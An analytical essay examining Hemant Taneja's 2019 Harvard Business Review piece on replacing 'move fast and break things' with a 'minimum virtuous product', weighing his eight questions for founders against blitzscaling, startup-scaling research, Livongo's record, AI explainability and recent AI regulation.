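# Hemant Taneja's Essay "The Era of 'Move Fast and Break Things' Is Over"

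## What the essay says and where it came from

"The Era of 'Move Fast and Break Things' Is Over" is an essay published in *Harvard Business Review* on 22 January 2019 by the venture capitalist Hemant Taneja. Taneja argued that startups can no longer release products first and deal with the damage later, and that investors should look for founders who plan for harm in advance. He proposed a standard for a startup's first release, the "minimum virtuous product", and drew up eight questions for founders.

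Taneja set up the Silicon Valley operations of General Catalyst, a venture capital firm, in 2011, according to the investor Elad Gil in *Scaling responsibly, for your users and the world*. He invested early in Stripe, which processes online payments, Snap, which owns Snapchat, and Livongo, a diabetes-care company he helped create. Livongo later merged with Teladoc in a deal that HLTH's *Hemant Taneja* puts at $18.5 billion. Taneja is now General Catalyst's chief executive.

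A venture capital firm raises a fund from outside investors, such as pension funds and university endowments, and buys stakes in young companies. It usually makes its money when a company is sold to a larger one or lists its shares on a stock exchange, often many years later. Most of the stakes return little. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of twenty companies. Twelve fail, seven double the money and one returns it forty times over. The fund turns $100 million into $270 million, but if that last company had also failed, it would have lost $30 million. Venture capitalists therefore push for fast growth, because any of the twenty might be the one whose gains cover the other losses. They also have power over founders, since a company without profits needs someone to keep funding it.

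### The motto and the minimum viable product

The slogan in Taneja's title came from Facebook. Zuckerberg (2012) explained it to prospective investors in *Zuckerberg Letter to Shareholders in Advance of IPO*. In the passage NBC Bay Area reprinted, he wrote that most companies slow down as they grow because they come to fear mistakes more than missed opportunities. The slogan was a response to that fear, based on the idea that "if you never break anything, you're probably not moving fast enough."

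Zuckerberg meant the motto for his own staff, and the things they broke were mostly software. Facebook dropped it in 2014 for a practical reason. Zuckerberg told a developers' conference that fixing bugs "was slowing us down", The Washington Informer reported, and he announced a replacement, "Move fast with stable infra" (short for infrastructure). The newspaper's reporter concluded that "the era of breaking things is over", nearly five years before Taneja used almost the same words in his title.

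Taneja knew that Zuckerberg had meant "move fast and break things" as a rule for internal design and management. He used the motto more broadly to describe entrepreneurs' belief that more disruption is better. According to Taneja, founders had rushed products to consumers without asking why the older rules and institutions in their industries existed.

Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist and former editor of *Communications of the ACM*, described a similar shift from theory to slogan. The business scholar Clayton Christensen used "disruptive innovation" to describe how a simple product takes hold at the bottom of a market and moves up until it displaces established firms. In *Move Fast and Break Things*, Vardi argued that Silicon Valley took this description as advice, and then took disruption to mean breaking things. He used Uber as his example. He thought its business model was brilliant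 and its service far better than a taxi's, but the company treated the traffic laws it violated in many places as a technicality.

Much of Taneja's case depends on this wider reading. When engineers break their own software, their employer bears much of the harm and can usually reverse the change, but a company that breaks a licensing rule may harm taxi drivers, or passengers who never agreed to take part in an experiment. The wider reading is also less well supported as history, since Facebook's motto is poor evidence of what founders elsewhere believed about the law.

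The other idea Taneja set out to replace is the minimum viable product, a common startup practice that the entrepreneur Eric Ries did much to popularise. Ries defines it, in Startup Lessons Learned's *Minimum Viable Product* (2009), as the version of a new product that lets a team learn the most about its customers for the least effort. He wanted a middle course between founders who polish a product for years before anyone sees it and those who release early and often and rely on customer feedback to decide what to build. In his approach, a founder works out the smallest set of features worth releasing, releases it to customers and adds more as needed. For most entrepreneurs, according to Stanford eCorner's *Building the Minimum Viable Product* (2009), that means a product about one-eighth as robust as they would like.

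The method guards against building something nobody wants, a common and expensive failure. But the learning in Ries's definition is about customers, so a team can follow it perfectly and find out nothing about a customer's neighbours, a driver's competitors or the people a malicious user might target. Taneja's substitute keeps the small first release but requires the team to also learn from it how the product affects everyone it touches.

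### The setting in 2018

Taneja published the essay after a year of repeated examples at Facebook of the harm he describes. In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained personal data on tens of millions of Facebook users through a quiz app. Most of them had never opened the app, but it also collected data on its users' friends, which Facebook's rules then allowed. Zuckerberg testified before Congress in April. In November the company conceded that it had not done enough to stop people using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. In both cases, features that most people used harmlessly let a small number do serious damage, which was the pattern that most concerned Taneja.

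Large investors had also begun to talk about social purpose. Larry Fink runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, and writes every year to the chief executives of the companies it invests in. In *A Sense of Purpose*, Fink (2018) told them that "Society is demanding that companies, both public and private, serve a social purpose." He wrote that a company must benefit all its stakeholders, including shareholders, employees, customers and the communities where it operates. He warned that a company without a purpose will give in to short-term pressure and eventually earn its investors poor returns.

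Fink based his reasoning on how BlackRock holds shares. An index fund owns every company in an index, so its manager cannot sell a company's shares in protest while the company stays in the index. The manager can only vote and talk to the company, and Fink promised to double the size of the team that does both. He also gave chief executives a list of questions to ask themselves about their company's role in the community, effect on the environment, workforce diversity and readiness for automation.

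Taneja brought a similar message to a different kind of investor. BlackRock deals mainly with mature companies whose products and practices are already established. A venture capitalist meets a company when it may have only a few staff and no finished product, and can decline to invest. Changing course is easy at that stage, but there is also the least evidence about what the product will do.

### Earlier versions of the idea

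Taneja had worked out most of the essay's vocabulary in public during 2018, beginning with his book *Unscaled*, published that spring. *Unscaled* describes how AI and a wave of young companies are remaking the economy. It argues that large size, long the source of a company's strength, is becoming a liability because AI allows small firms to serve narrow markets and compete with giants.

Taneja explained the reasoning to Gil with the example of health care. Family doctors who knew their patients once served only the well-off. Hospitals brought basic care to everyone and treated infectious disease and injury very well, but as they grew, patients got only a few minutes with a physician who was busy typing notes. Taneja thought software could restore some of the personal attention while still reaching everyone. He said "We're in the hot seat" because startups would then be running services that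 people depend on.

*Unscaled* already called for accountability, transparency and explainability in AI, according to Stanford eCorner's *Build, Don't Break* (2021). In All Turtles' *Little Giants*, an April 2018 podcast, Taneja discussed the book, and the hosts also took a listener's question about regulating Facebook after the Cambridge Analytica scandal.

The fullest early statement of the essay's argument is Taneja's interview in *High Growth Handbook* (Gil, 2018), a manual for fast-growing companies published that July. Taneja told Gil that Silicon Valley's habit of backing the hacker who "moves fast, breaks things, and iterates" did not suit products that shape people's health, schooling or finances. He preferred an "empathetic entrepreneur", who works out the responsible way to serve customers and builds it into the minimum viable product "even if it comes at the expense of some growth".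 He did not yet use the word "virtuous" for this idea.

Large corporations have long had corporate social responsibility programmes, and Taneja wanted startups to have an equivalent, which he called "startup social responsibility". Startups would be open about how their algorithms deliver a service and measure whether their success depends on bias or discrimination. He also suggested "algorithmic canaries", software that raises an alarm when a product has unintended effects.

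Taneja also answered the objection that a careful company will lose to a reckless one. He told Gil that the big regulated markets now opening up, such as health care and finance, are not winner-take-all. Millions of small businesses need payroll software, for instance, and several suppliers can prosper by serving them. Each company has its own best rate of growth, which depends on how fast it can hire and how complicated its operations are. If that is right, a company that accepts some delay for the sake of safety will grow less but stay in business. The answer is much weaker for social networks, whose scandals prompted the essay, because users go where other users are.

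Some of his examples fit the argument badly. He named Zenefits, Theranos and Uber as companies that took shortcuts to grow and put employees, customers and others at risk. But Theranos sold blood tests that did not work, and American prosecutors charged its founder with fraud in June 2018, so poor foresight was not its problem.

"Less regulation implies more innovation", Taneja told Gil. He presented openness about algorithms as a way to win regulators' trust and avoid stricter rules. His approach, which he called responsible innovation, was thus partly a defence of the industry's freedom to govern itself.

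The phrase "minimum virtuous product" appeared that September, four months before the essay. All Turtles, an AI product company, ran eight podcast episodes built around *Unscaled*. In them, the company's co-founder Phil Libin talked with Taneja and Ronda Scott of General Catalyst. The All Turtles episode list dates the episode on algorithmic canaries to 11 September and "The Minimum Virtuous Product" to 13 September. All Turtles' summary of *The Minimum Virtuous Product* names Airbnb, Uber and Facebook as companies that lost the public's favour when their products caused damage, even if their founders meant well. It recommends building moral principles into the design from the start, the same three that *Unscaled* had asked of AI.

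That episode also sorted online problems into unintended consequences, intended consequences that are legal, and intended consequences that are illegal. The essay's advice to plan ahead is sensible for harm that nobody wanted, and prosecutors can handle fraud. The advice is less help when the harm is legal and deliberate, because the founder already foresees the effect and is counting on it. Vardi mentions, for example, products that companies design, with psychologists' help, to hold children's attention for profit.

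### The argument and the eight questions

Taneja argued that new technologies such as genomics, drones and 3D printing will affect people's lives far more than the apps of the previous decade did. Meanwhile, the public is tiring of what it sees as abuses by technology companies, and will favour businesses that help to solve economic, social and environmental problems. Moving fast without regard for consequences is therefore becoming untenable, both commercially and morally. In his view, a startup should test its first product for its effect on all stakeholders and build in guards against harm. It is not enough that most people use the product well if a few can use it to do great damage. Founders need to predict only what a careful person could foresee. Investors choose which founders get the chance to build, so they should back those who accept this duty, and Taneja argued that such companies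 will also make better investments.

The first half of that argument is a forecast about technology and public opinion, and the second is a recommendation. A reader could accept either half without the other. They might think founders owe strangers some care but doubt that customers will reward virtue, or they might expect customers to reward it and see no need for a new duty.

Taneja's eight questions make the recommendation part of due diligence, the checks an investor makes on a company before putting money in. He addressed investors first, and founders through them. This suits the way startups are funded, but a founder who can raise money elsewhere doesn't have to answer the questions. This approach also leaves investors, who profit when the company grows, to judge what counts as harm.

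Taneja returned to the essay in a talk at Stanford in March 2021. In Stanford eCorner's *Focus on Mindset and Mechanisms* (2021), he argued that the vast majority of founders do not intend to cause social harm, so they need the habit of thinking about second- and third-order effects, the consequences of a product's consequences. For example, a home-rental site lets owners earn money from spare rooms, but some landlords then move whole flats out of the long-term market, which may raise rents in the district. He wanted founders to keep monitoring such effects after launch.

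Examining companies one at a time misses some of their combined effects. Taneja had given Gil an example himself. Some Bay Area companies were building self-driving trucks, others were working on extending human life, and basic income was being tested. If all of it succeeded, three million American truck drivers would live decades longer without a job, on a stipend. Taneja called this outcome "terrifying", and it could happen even if each founder answered an investor's questions honestly and well.

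Only one of the eight questions is about AI, and the other seven apply equally well to a company that rents out scooters. This is a marked change from 2018, when Taneja presented AI as the force remaking the economy and, in the podcast series, as a tool for measuring the harm from products.

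## The minimum virtuous product and the duties of founders

### What the term requires

In *The Era of “Move Fast and Break Things” Is Over*, Taneja defined his central idea, the minimum virtuous product, as a new offering that tests for "the effect on stakeholders" and includes guards against potential harm.

Livongo, the diabetes company Taneja helped create, can illustrate how a minimum virtuous product differs from a minimum viable one. Taneja told Gil that Livongo gives patients a connected glucose meter, analyses the readings with machine learning and steps in when someone should change their diet or exercise. A minimum viable version would show whether patients use the meter and whether employers will pay for it. A minimum virtuous version might also have to show that the advice is safe for patients with kidney disease and that employers cannot see which of their workers are ill. Taneja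 did not say how much testing is enough or what result should stop a release.

The minimum virtuous product concerns what a company sells, whereas corporate social responsibility is usually separate from the main business, as with charitable giving. Taneja later criticized social responsibility more sharply in an extract from his 2022 book *Intended Consequences*, published by 3D InCites as *Two Pillars* (2022). He wrote that it and similar movements "rely almost entirely on good intentions", and that financial results almost always take priority when the two conflict. He wanted companies to choose business models that reward good effects, and to track "key consequence indicators" to check whether they are on course. In 2019 he had put more weight on character, writing that he looked for empathy in founders "more than anything". But if companies usually put financial results ahead of good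 intentions, an investor learns rather little from finding that a founder is empathetic.

"Responsible innovation", Taneja's name for his approach, already had an academic meaning. Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten published a framework under that name in 2013, for governing research and new technology. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, describe its four parts. Innovators explore possible effects without claiming to predict them, bring the public and other affected groups into the discussion, question their own purposes, and change direction or pace in response to what they learn. Taneja's version has plenty about exploring effects and some about changing course, but little about involving the people affected. His founders test a product's effect on stakeholders, but the stakeholders do not choose what to test for or decide whether the results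 are acceptable.

Taneja left open who decides what counts as virtuous. In practice the founder decides first and the investor second, and both own shares in the company. Even investors who take the duty seriously can disagree about what it requires. Taneja worried that only the rich would be able to afford gene editing. Hoffman and Yeh, in *Responsible Blitzscaling*, a chapter of a 2018 book on fast growth, worried that someone would use it to engineer a deadly pandemic. A company that made gene-editing tools cheap and widely available would do well by Taneja's test and badly by theirs. Genus and Stirling argue that reflection on values has to be a public practice, and more than "a private process of self-questioning", but an interview between a founder and an investor takes place in private.

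### Statistical and comprehensive virtue

Taneja grew up in India, moved to the United States in his teens, and uses Facebook to keep in touch with childhood friends. He wrote that most people use it in similarly harmless ways. He called such a product statistically virtuous, meaning good in the great majority of its uses. He did not consider Facebook comprehensively virtuous, because a small number of malicious users had caused major harm that the company failed to anticipate and prevent.

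A high average might not be enough. Suppose a platform has a billion users and 99.9% of them are harmless. The other 0.1% are a million people, and raising the harmless share to 99.99% would still leave 100,000. When the same platform had a thousand users, it would have had about one bad one, and the staff could have dealt with that person by hand. Hoffman and Yeh similarly argued that if Facebook had remained a network for Ivy League students, the damage from its problems with privacy and false news would have been mostly local. A product can become dangerous through growth alone, which may be why Taneja's second question to founders is how they will "sustain" its virtue.

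How much each bad user can do matters more than how many there are. Cambridge Analytica was one firm, and Facebook could have blocked its mass data collection without identifying any malicious users. Fraud and harassment are harder to prevent through design because they rely on the same features as ordinary conversation.

No open platform could be comprehensively virtuous if that means nobody ever misuses it. If a filter caught 99% of the one million malicious ones among the same billion users and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else, it would miss 10,000 malicious users and flag almost ten million innocent ones. A stricter filter would miss fewer malicious users but flag more innocent ones. The company could instead check every user's identity and read every post before publishing it, but then the platform would hardly be open.

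Taneja's wording allows a more modest reading. He faulted Facebook for failing to prevent its "worst-case scenarios", which are only a fraction of all misuse, and a few lines later he asked only that entrepreneurs have a plan for such risks. An open platform can do that, for instance by limiting how many strangers a new account may contact in a day. But on this reading, statistical and comprehensive virtue differ only in degree, and someone still has to decide which scenarios are bad enough to count.

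### Reasonable foresight

Taneja takes his standard for how much a founder must predict from his friend DJ Patil, a former chief data scientist of the United States, who asks for reasonable foresight and not "perfect clairvoyance". This is sensible, since nobody can fairly blame a founder for missing what no careful person would have seen. But Taneja's own examples show that the standard leaves out a good deal.

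Taneja first asks founders what systemic change they hope to create. His example is a startup working to extend human life. He would want its minimum virtuous product to address the risk that the wealthy would live twice as long as the middle class and three times as long as the poor. He would also want it to address people's need to support themselves for more years while automation left them with less work.

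A careful founder could foresee both effects, as Taneja did. But the startup has some control over access to its treatment, through its prices and licences, and almost none over jobs, which other companies are automating and no feature of a longevity drug will restore. The startup also could not use a first product to test for either effect, because nobody would know for decades how much longer its users lived. An investor can reasonably expect this founder to have thought about work and pensions, but the founder has a duty to prevent a harm only if they can control it as well as foresee it.

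The second question concerns CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. Taneja feared that wealthy people would buy looks, athletic ability and intelligence for their children and so create a biological divide. This harm is easy to foresee but hard to prevent. He saw two possible outcomes: either society passes regulation, which may kill innovation, or companies and regulators work together on unequal access, which he called "clearly preferable". A company can lower its own prices, but it cannot stop a rival clinic from selling only to the rich. That would take a rule binding on everyone, which is the kind of regulation he hoped to avoid. Wider access also would not satisfy people who object to editing children for their looks at all, because it would mean more edited children.

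A more general objection, now known as the Collingridge dilemma, comes from the British scholar David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, people can still control a technology, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Later they know more, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling). Taneja's questions come early, when an investor has the most influence over a company but the least information about its effects.

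The usual reply, which Taneja also gave in a 2021 talk published by Stanford eCorner, is that foresight must go together with monitoring. This deals with only half of the dilemma, because a company that monitors its product will learn of harm sooner but may find it no easier to fix. Taneja (2022) acknowledged this a year later in *The Era of Blitzscaling Is Over*, writing that many founders plan to grow first and repair the damage afterwards, but that by then "their business model is baked". Even if engineers can withdraw a software feature overnight, a company that earns most of its revenue from that feature will be slow to do so.

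Genus and Stirling list several strategies that Collingridge proposed besides watching for mistakes, including keeping options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. They add that a system of many small units leaves more options than one built on a few very large ones. A startup might follow this advice by launching in one city first, or by keeping a second source of revenue so that it can afford to give up the first. Growing slowly also helps, because a smaller company has less to undo.

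### Growing more slowly

Taneja's fourth question for founders is what growth rate would be best for their company and how they will stay accountable as it expands. He wanted them to admit that a virtuous product may have to grow more slowly. He also predicted that premature growth would hurt companies in the market, since newer and more specialised products can now quickly replace a poor service.

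Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, had just published the opposite advice with Chris Yeh in *Blitzscaling* (2018). Hoffman told Fortune (2018) that blitzscaling means "prioritizing speed over efficiency" even under uncertainty. A blitzscaling company knowingly wastes some of its money to grow faster.

Reid Hoffman's argument for blitzscaling works best for networks. In *The LinkedIn co-founder on "Blitzscaling" a company while mitigating risk* (Brancaccio and Mehta, 2018), he explained that LinkedIn had little value until a great many people had joined, and that the first company to learn how to serve a mass market often sets the terms for the others. He therefore advised founders to launch a product early enough to be embarrassed by it, put off worrying about revenue, and even neglect their current customers to gain far more later. Hoffman and Yeh also argued that a government that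 slows its own companies with inflexible laws makes it easier for irresponsible foreign companies to dominate new industries.

Hoffman was less reckless than this makes him sound. He agreed "one hundred percent" that medical devices need more care before release. Hoffman and Yeh also give founders advice close to Taneja's first question. They say that while a company is still small enough to change or abandon its business, its founders should imagine it as a global giant and work out whom it would hurt.

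They differ more over which harms can wait. Hoffman and Yeh sort risks by whether they are known and whether they are systemic, meaning able to damage a whole system and not just part of it. If a risk is unknown and local, they advise founders to "let it burn". They treat the case of a guest who wrecked a host's home in San Francisco in 2011 as systemic because it could have lost Airbnb the trust of its hosts. By the same reasoning, equally serious harm to a neighbour, whose trust Airbnb does not need, might count as local and be left alone. Taneja's standard is better here because it covers everyone the product affects.

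To show that speed does damage, Taneja compared two companies that sell payroll and benefits software to small businesses. Zenefits gave its software away and earned commissions on the health insurance it sold to its users. Its valuation rose from $500 million to $4.5 billion in about a year, and it aimed for $100 million in revenue in 2016. Under pressure to sell, it let brokers work in states where they had no licence, and it paid nearly $9 million in fines. Its chief executive resigned in early 2016. The company then lost half its valuation and laid off nearly half its staff.

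Gusto charged a subscription from the start and grew more slowly at first. Its chief executive, Joshua Reeves, watches whether customers are having problems, whether employees are burning out, and whether the company spends more to win and serve customers than it can sustain. He takes bad results as a sign to slow down and results that look too comfortable as a sign to speed up. Investors valued Gusto at about $4 billion in 2020.

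Taneja's firm had invested in Gusto, and he chose to compare it with Zenefits after he knew how both companies had turned out. The companies also differed in more than speed. Commissions gave Zenefits' staff a reason to push products that customers did not need, and would have done so at any rate of growth.

*When do startups scale* (Lee and Kim, 2024) offers much broader evidence, drawn from 6.3 million job advertisements by over 38,000 American startups founded since 2011. Companies do not announce when they begin to scale, so Lee and Kim used a startup's first advertisement for a manager or a salesperson as the sign, as Strategic Management Society's *Ready to Scale Your Startup* explains. On average, this advertisement appeared four years after founding. Startups that scaled six to twelve months after founding were 20% to 40% more likely to fail, according to Knowledge at Wharton. These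 figures are relative, so if 50 in every 100 of the other startups failed, 60 to 70 in every 100 of the early scalers would.

Lee and Kim describe a trade-off between waiting to scale, which gives competitors time to copy a startup's idea, and scaling early, which may commit the startup to an idea that does not work. The second risk appeared to be larger, and startups that scaled early were not detectably more likely to be successfully sold or listed on a stock market. The link between early scaling and failure was especially strong for platform companies, on which the case for blitzscaling rests.

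I would not treat this as a refutation of Hoffman.

The study is observational, and founders with poor judgement may both hire too soon and run their companies badly, in which case slower hiring would not have saved them. It also measures something slightly different from blitzscaling, a term that Hoffman and Yeh (2019), in *The Blitzscaling Basics*, reserve for a startup that already has "a killer product", a clear market and a strong distribution channel. Few companies have all of these in their first year. The study also falls short for Taneja's purposes because it counts failed companies, and a company can prosper while it harms other people.

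*Firm Growth and the Job Satisfaction of the Startup Workforce* (Bort, Wiklund and Yu, 2025) comes closer to what he cares about, since employees are stakeholders too. Among 7,962 employees of 263 startups, job satisfaction rose with moderate headcount growth and fell when that growth was very fast. Rapid sales growth also lowered satisfaction indirectly, through problems with managers' performance. These findings support Reeves's habit of watching for burnout, but the study doesn't cover neighbours, competitors or anyone else outside the firm.

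Lee and Kim's findings also create a difficulty for Taneja. Early scalers ran fewer A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results, and the researchers recommend running more. Taneja had said that such experiments were acceptable in games but not in health or education, according to Stanford eCorner's *The Promises and Perils of AI* (2021). Yet founders need some way to test a minimum virtuous product's effect on stakeholders. Medical researchers handle this problem with informed consent and outside review, and Taneja could have asked founders for something similar.

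### Black-box AI

The fifth question is about using data and AI responsibly. Taneja wrote that founders cannot keep their users, the cooperation of regulators and the trust of consumers over the long term if they build black-box AI, whose reasoning people cannot follow. Founders should be able to explain in fairly simple terms why their algorithms tend to reach the conclusions they do.

This has been a poor forecast of adoption. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had more than 800 million weekly users in October 2025, as Tech.eu reported in "ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman". In its "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026), OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in all. ChatGPT runs on a neural network, a system that learns from huge amounts of text instead of following rules that engineers wrote. OpenAI can describe the training and test the results, but it cannot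 fully explain why the model gave a particular answer. People may use a product they do not trust, and regulators may yet become less cooperative, but nearly eight years after the essay, the lack of an explanation has not kept users away.

Taneja's moral claim does not depend on that forecast. He asked whether readers would trust an AI's medical diagnosis without a basic understanding of its method, or let an AI that could not explain itself give an opinion on their criminal sentence. The popularity of chatbots for writing emails has no bearing on whether a court may use such an AI in sentencing.

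His two examples deserve different answers. A patient mainly needs the diagnosis to be right, and doctors have long prescribed some drugs because trials showed that they worked, before anyone knew how. Good evidence of accuracy could justify using a diagnostic system that its makers cannot explain, although an explanation would help doctors catch its errors. A court, however, owes a defendant reasons, which an accurate but unexplained prediction does not provide. The defendant cannot go to a different court, and without reasons has nothing specific to challenge on appeal.

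### Harm already done

Taneja asked founders to foresee harm, guard against it and watch for it, but he did not ask who should pay when these precautions fail. Courts use a similar idea of reasonable foresight in negligence cases to help decide whether an injured person receives compensation. Taneja used it to help decide which startups to fund, and a funding decision does not compensate the people a startup injures.

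Genus and Stirling complain that academic writers on responsible innovation also tend to neglect accountability, which includes holding innovators responsible for the consequences of what they have already done. Oddly, Hoffman and Yeh offer better examples of it. After the 2011 incident, Airbnb promised to cover up to $50,000 in property damage to hosts' homes, and PayPal absorbed the cost of credit card fraud while it improved its detection.

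Both companies were protecting their own users, whose trust they needed. A ninth question could have asked founders how they would compensate anyone their product injures, customer or not. Founders who expected to pay for such injuries would also have a financial reason to look for them early, and Taneja came to think that good intentions seldom last without a financial incentive.

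## The duties of investors and the claim that responsibility pays

The financial incentive Taneja offered in 2019 was better investment returns. He gave investors one main duty, which was to ask all eight questions before putting money into a company. Taneja wrote that every company must be able to answer them, but he did not say which answers should rule a company out. He called this "the wise approach" for venture capitalists as well as a benefit to society. His case depends on four claims:

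- The public will turn away from companies that do harm.
- Regulators will overcorrect unless companies engage with them early.
- Companies that serve people better will beat those that do not.
- The questions show an investor which founders have foresight.

### Who pays and who gets hurt

Customers can punish a harmful company only if they know about the harm, care about it and have an alternative. Often the people harmed are not customers, like the neighbours of a noisy holiday flat, so they have no business to take elsewhere.

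Taneja acknowledged this problem in the 2021 talk published by Stanford eCorner, where he called advertising "a misaligned business model" because one group pays and another benefits. He thought health care was worse, since a third party often makes the decision. His remedy was to look for the part of a market where these interests coincide. Livongo, for example, sold its diabetes service to employers that paid their workers' medical bills themselves and so stood to gain if the workers became healthier. This is good business advice, but Taneja accepted that this part might be only "a small sliver" of the market.

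AI offers a test of whether public disapproval drives customers away. A poll by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC, found that 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly ("Most adults think AI is developing too fast", October 2026). Yet OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, most of whom live outside the United States, show no sign of boycotting it.

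A person can reasonably use a product and wish its makers would slow down. Someone who gives up a chatbot loses the use of it without noticeably affecting the industry, but the same person can vote for a candidate who promises to restrain every company at once. Public anger may therefore affect companies more through the law than through lost sales, which makes Taneja's claim about regulators more important.

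### Early engagement with regulators

The eighth question is how a company adapts to regulation and takes account of the people its product affects. Taneja thought it inconsistent to pitch a disruptive, billion-dollar company and expect regulators to leave it alone. At a minimum, he wanted founders to know who makes the decisions in their market and when to approach them. He warned that if companies did not engage early, regulators would overcorrect, "destroying economic value and crippling American competitiveness".

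Taneja's sixth question, about whether a business helps others to innovate, included a similar warning for large platforms. He borrowed Bill Gates's definition, under which something is a platform if its users gain more economic value than the company that created it is worth. He thought Amazon, Google and Facebook had in effect become monopolies. A small retailer on Amazon, for instance, supplies some of the sales data that helps Amazon compete against it. Taneja wanted such companies to price fairly and support innovation by others, and saw restrictive regulation as the only alternative. But the Amazon example also weakens his claim that better service wins, because a retailer that cannot match Amazon's data may lose even if it treats its customers better.

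The AI laws passed since 2019 have been fairly mild. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The Paypers (November 2026), in "New York RAISE Act", reported that the act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. That threshold excludes almost all startups, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than a day's revenue for any company covered.

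Taneja could reply that the laws are mild because companies engaged. They did, but not always in the constructive way he recommended. In 2024 California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill, after technology companies and investors lobbied against it. Amnesty International's *Silicon Shadows* (2023) mentions allegations that some companies and investors who publicly acknowledged AI's dangers had privately urged officials not to class the sector as "high risk". A company can win a lenient law by lobbying well, whether or not its product is safe. Taneja's warning therefore gives founders a good reason to talk to regulators, but a much weaker reason to build in safeguards.

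Some founders do better by ignoring regulators at first. In *Risk-Seeking Governance*, the law professors Broughman and Wansley (2023) discuss "regulatory entrepreneurship", in which a startup sells an illegal product and hopes it becomes popular enough to change the law. They consider this highly risky for the company but a way to improve its chance of enormous success.

### Livongo

Taneja's third question is how a company can do the most for each individual. He cites Livongo as evidence that small, specialised companies can do this better than giants. Older approaches sorted diabetes patients into type 1 and type 2 and gave each group standard treatment, whereas Livongo offered each person individual advice.

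Taneja told Livongo's story more fully in his Stanford eCorner talk. In 2012 he invited Glen Tullman, an entrepreneur whose son has diabetes, to meet eight or nine founders of health technology companies. Tullman concluded that none of the companies would work, and Taneja agreed. Taneja had arranged the meetings partly to persuade Tullman to build something better with him. They wanted to monitor patients' readings continuously, because a doctor who saw a patient four times a year learned little about the days between visits. They estimated that people with diabetes and other conditions cost the American health system about $350 billion, and they aimed to remove $100 billion of that. Livongo went public in 2019 and agreed to the $18.5 billion merger with Teladoc the following year.

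Livongo investors who sold soon after the deal did very well. Teladoc had paid mostly in its own shares, which later fell steeply. In 2022 Teladoc wrote off $13.4 billion of goodwill, most of it from Livongo. Goodwill is the part of an acquisition's price above the value of the assets the buyer can identify. The write-off is weak evidence about Livongo's product, though, because many technology shares were falling at the time and Teladoc had bought near the top of the market.

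The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a nonprofit that evaluates digital health products, provided better evidence in its 2024 report on digital diabetes tools. It concluded that most of them, including Livongo's, improved blood sugar only slightly more than usual care did and increased health spending. Patients may still value the convenience and peace of mind that Taneja wanted to give them. But he had also set out to cut costs by making people healthier, and the report is strong evidence that Livongo fell short of that goal. Its early investors could make a great deal of money before anyone independent had established whether the service worked.

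The merger is also somewhat at odds with Taneja's concern about monopolies. He explained that he preferred combining the two leading companies to having them "competing and killing each other".

### Diversity

Taneja supported his seventh question, on how a company defines and promotes diversity, with figures about both fairness and profit. Women owned 35% of American businesses, but all-female teams had received less than 3% of venture capital the previous year, while all-male teams had received 79%. He called this a "sustained market failure".

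All businesses are a poor comparison group because most are shops, restaurants and other firms that would never seek venture capital. Broughman and Wansley put venture-backed startups at less than a quarter of one percent of new businesses. A fairer comparison would include only founders who want venture funding. The gap might still be large, but Taneja's figures don't measure it.

Taneja's evidence on profit came partly from First Round, a venture capital firm that found its companies with a female founder had performed 63% better than those with all-male founding teams. The figure comes from one firm's investments, and in venture capital a few companies produce most of the gains. First Round was an early investor in Uber, which two men founded, and including or excluding a company that successful could decide which group comes out ahead. The gap could also arise because investors demand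 more from women before funding them, so that the women who raise money tend to run better companies. That would support Taneja's complaint about bias, but it would not show that adding a woman to a founding team improves its results.

Taneja also cited research by the consultancy McKinsey. In *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited* (2024), the accounting scholars Jeremiah Green and John Hand tried to reproduce McKinsey's findings for the large American companies in the S&P 500. They found no statistically significant link between executives' racial and ethnic diversity and financial performance. McKinsey had also measured profits over the years before it measured diversity, so the financial success might have come before the diversity. Green and Hand did not test startups, but their result removes much of the support for Taneja's general claim.

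Foresight is a better argument for the seventh question. Amnesty International's *Risky Business* (2021) argues that investors and startups without women or minorities are less likely to consider how a technology will affect those groups. In 2020, 65% of American venture capital firms had no female investment partner. Taneja advised standardising interviews, asking for a sample of work and reviewing CVs without names. A founder can follow this advice for the sake of fairness, without expecting a 63% gain.

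### What an investor can learn from the answers

Taneja published his questions in a magazine that founders read, so they can rehearse their answers. Preparing at least makes them think about the subject, but it also makes it hard for investors to tell whether a founder means what he or she says.

Investors have time to check how a founder has handled safety. Amnesty International cites a 2016 survey of 889 venture capitalists, whose firms spent an average of 118 hours on due diligence for each deal and called ten references. They could use some of those calls to ask former colleagues whether the founder ever delayed a release because it was unsafe.

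An investor could also ask founders to give something up as evidence of their commitment. Broughman and Wansley describe an older theory of venture capital in which contract terms help investors sort founders. Founders who doubt their own business are less willing to accept shares in place of salary, so accepting them is a sign of confidence. The same reasoning could apply to virtue, since a founder who signs away the right to sell customers' data reveals more about their intentions than one who only promises to respect privacy. Taneja did not propose any such terms, although an investor drafting a contract is in a good position to demand them.

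Even an investor who can identify a careful founder may prefer a reckless one. Suppose investors have put $20 million into a startup for 40% of its shares. The startup can accept a guaranteed sale for $25 million, or gamble on a plan that has a one-in-ten chance of making it worth $1 billion and will otherwise leave it worthless. Venture capitalists usually have the right to get their money back first in a poor sale, so they would take $20 million and leave the founder $5 million. The gamble would bring them $40 million on average. If they back twenty companies that take such gambles, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88%.

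The founder has only one company and would have a nine in ten chance of ending up with nothing, so is reluctant to take the risk. Broughman and Wansley argue that venture capitalists overcome this reluctance through an unspoken bargain. Founders take the risk, and in return investors may let them sell some shares early, keep their jobs when the company struggles, or find a soft landing if it fails.

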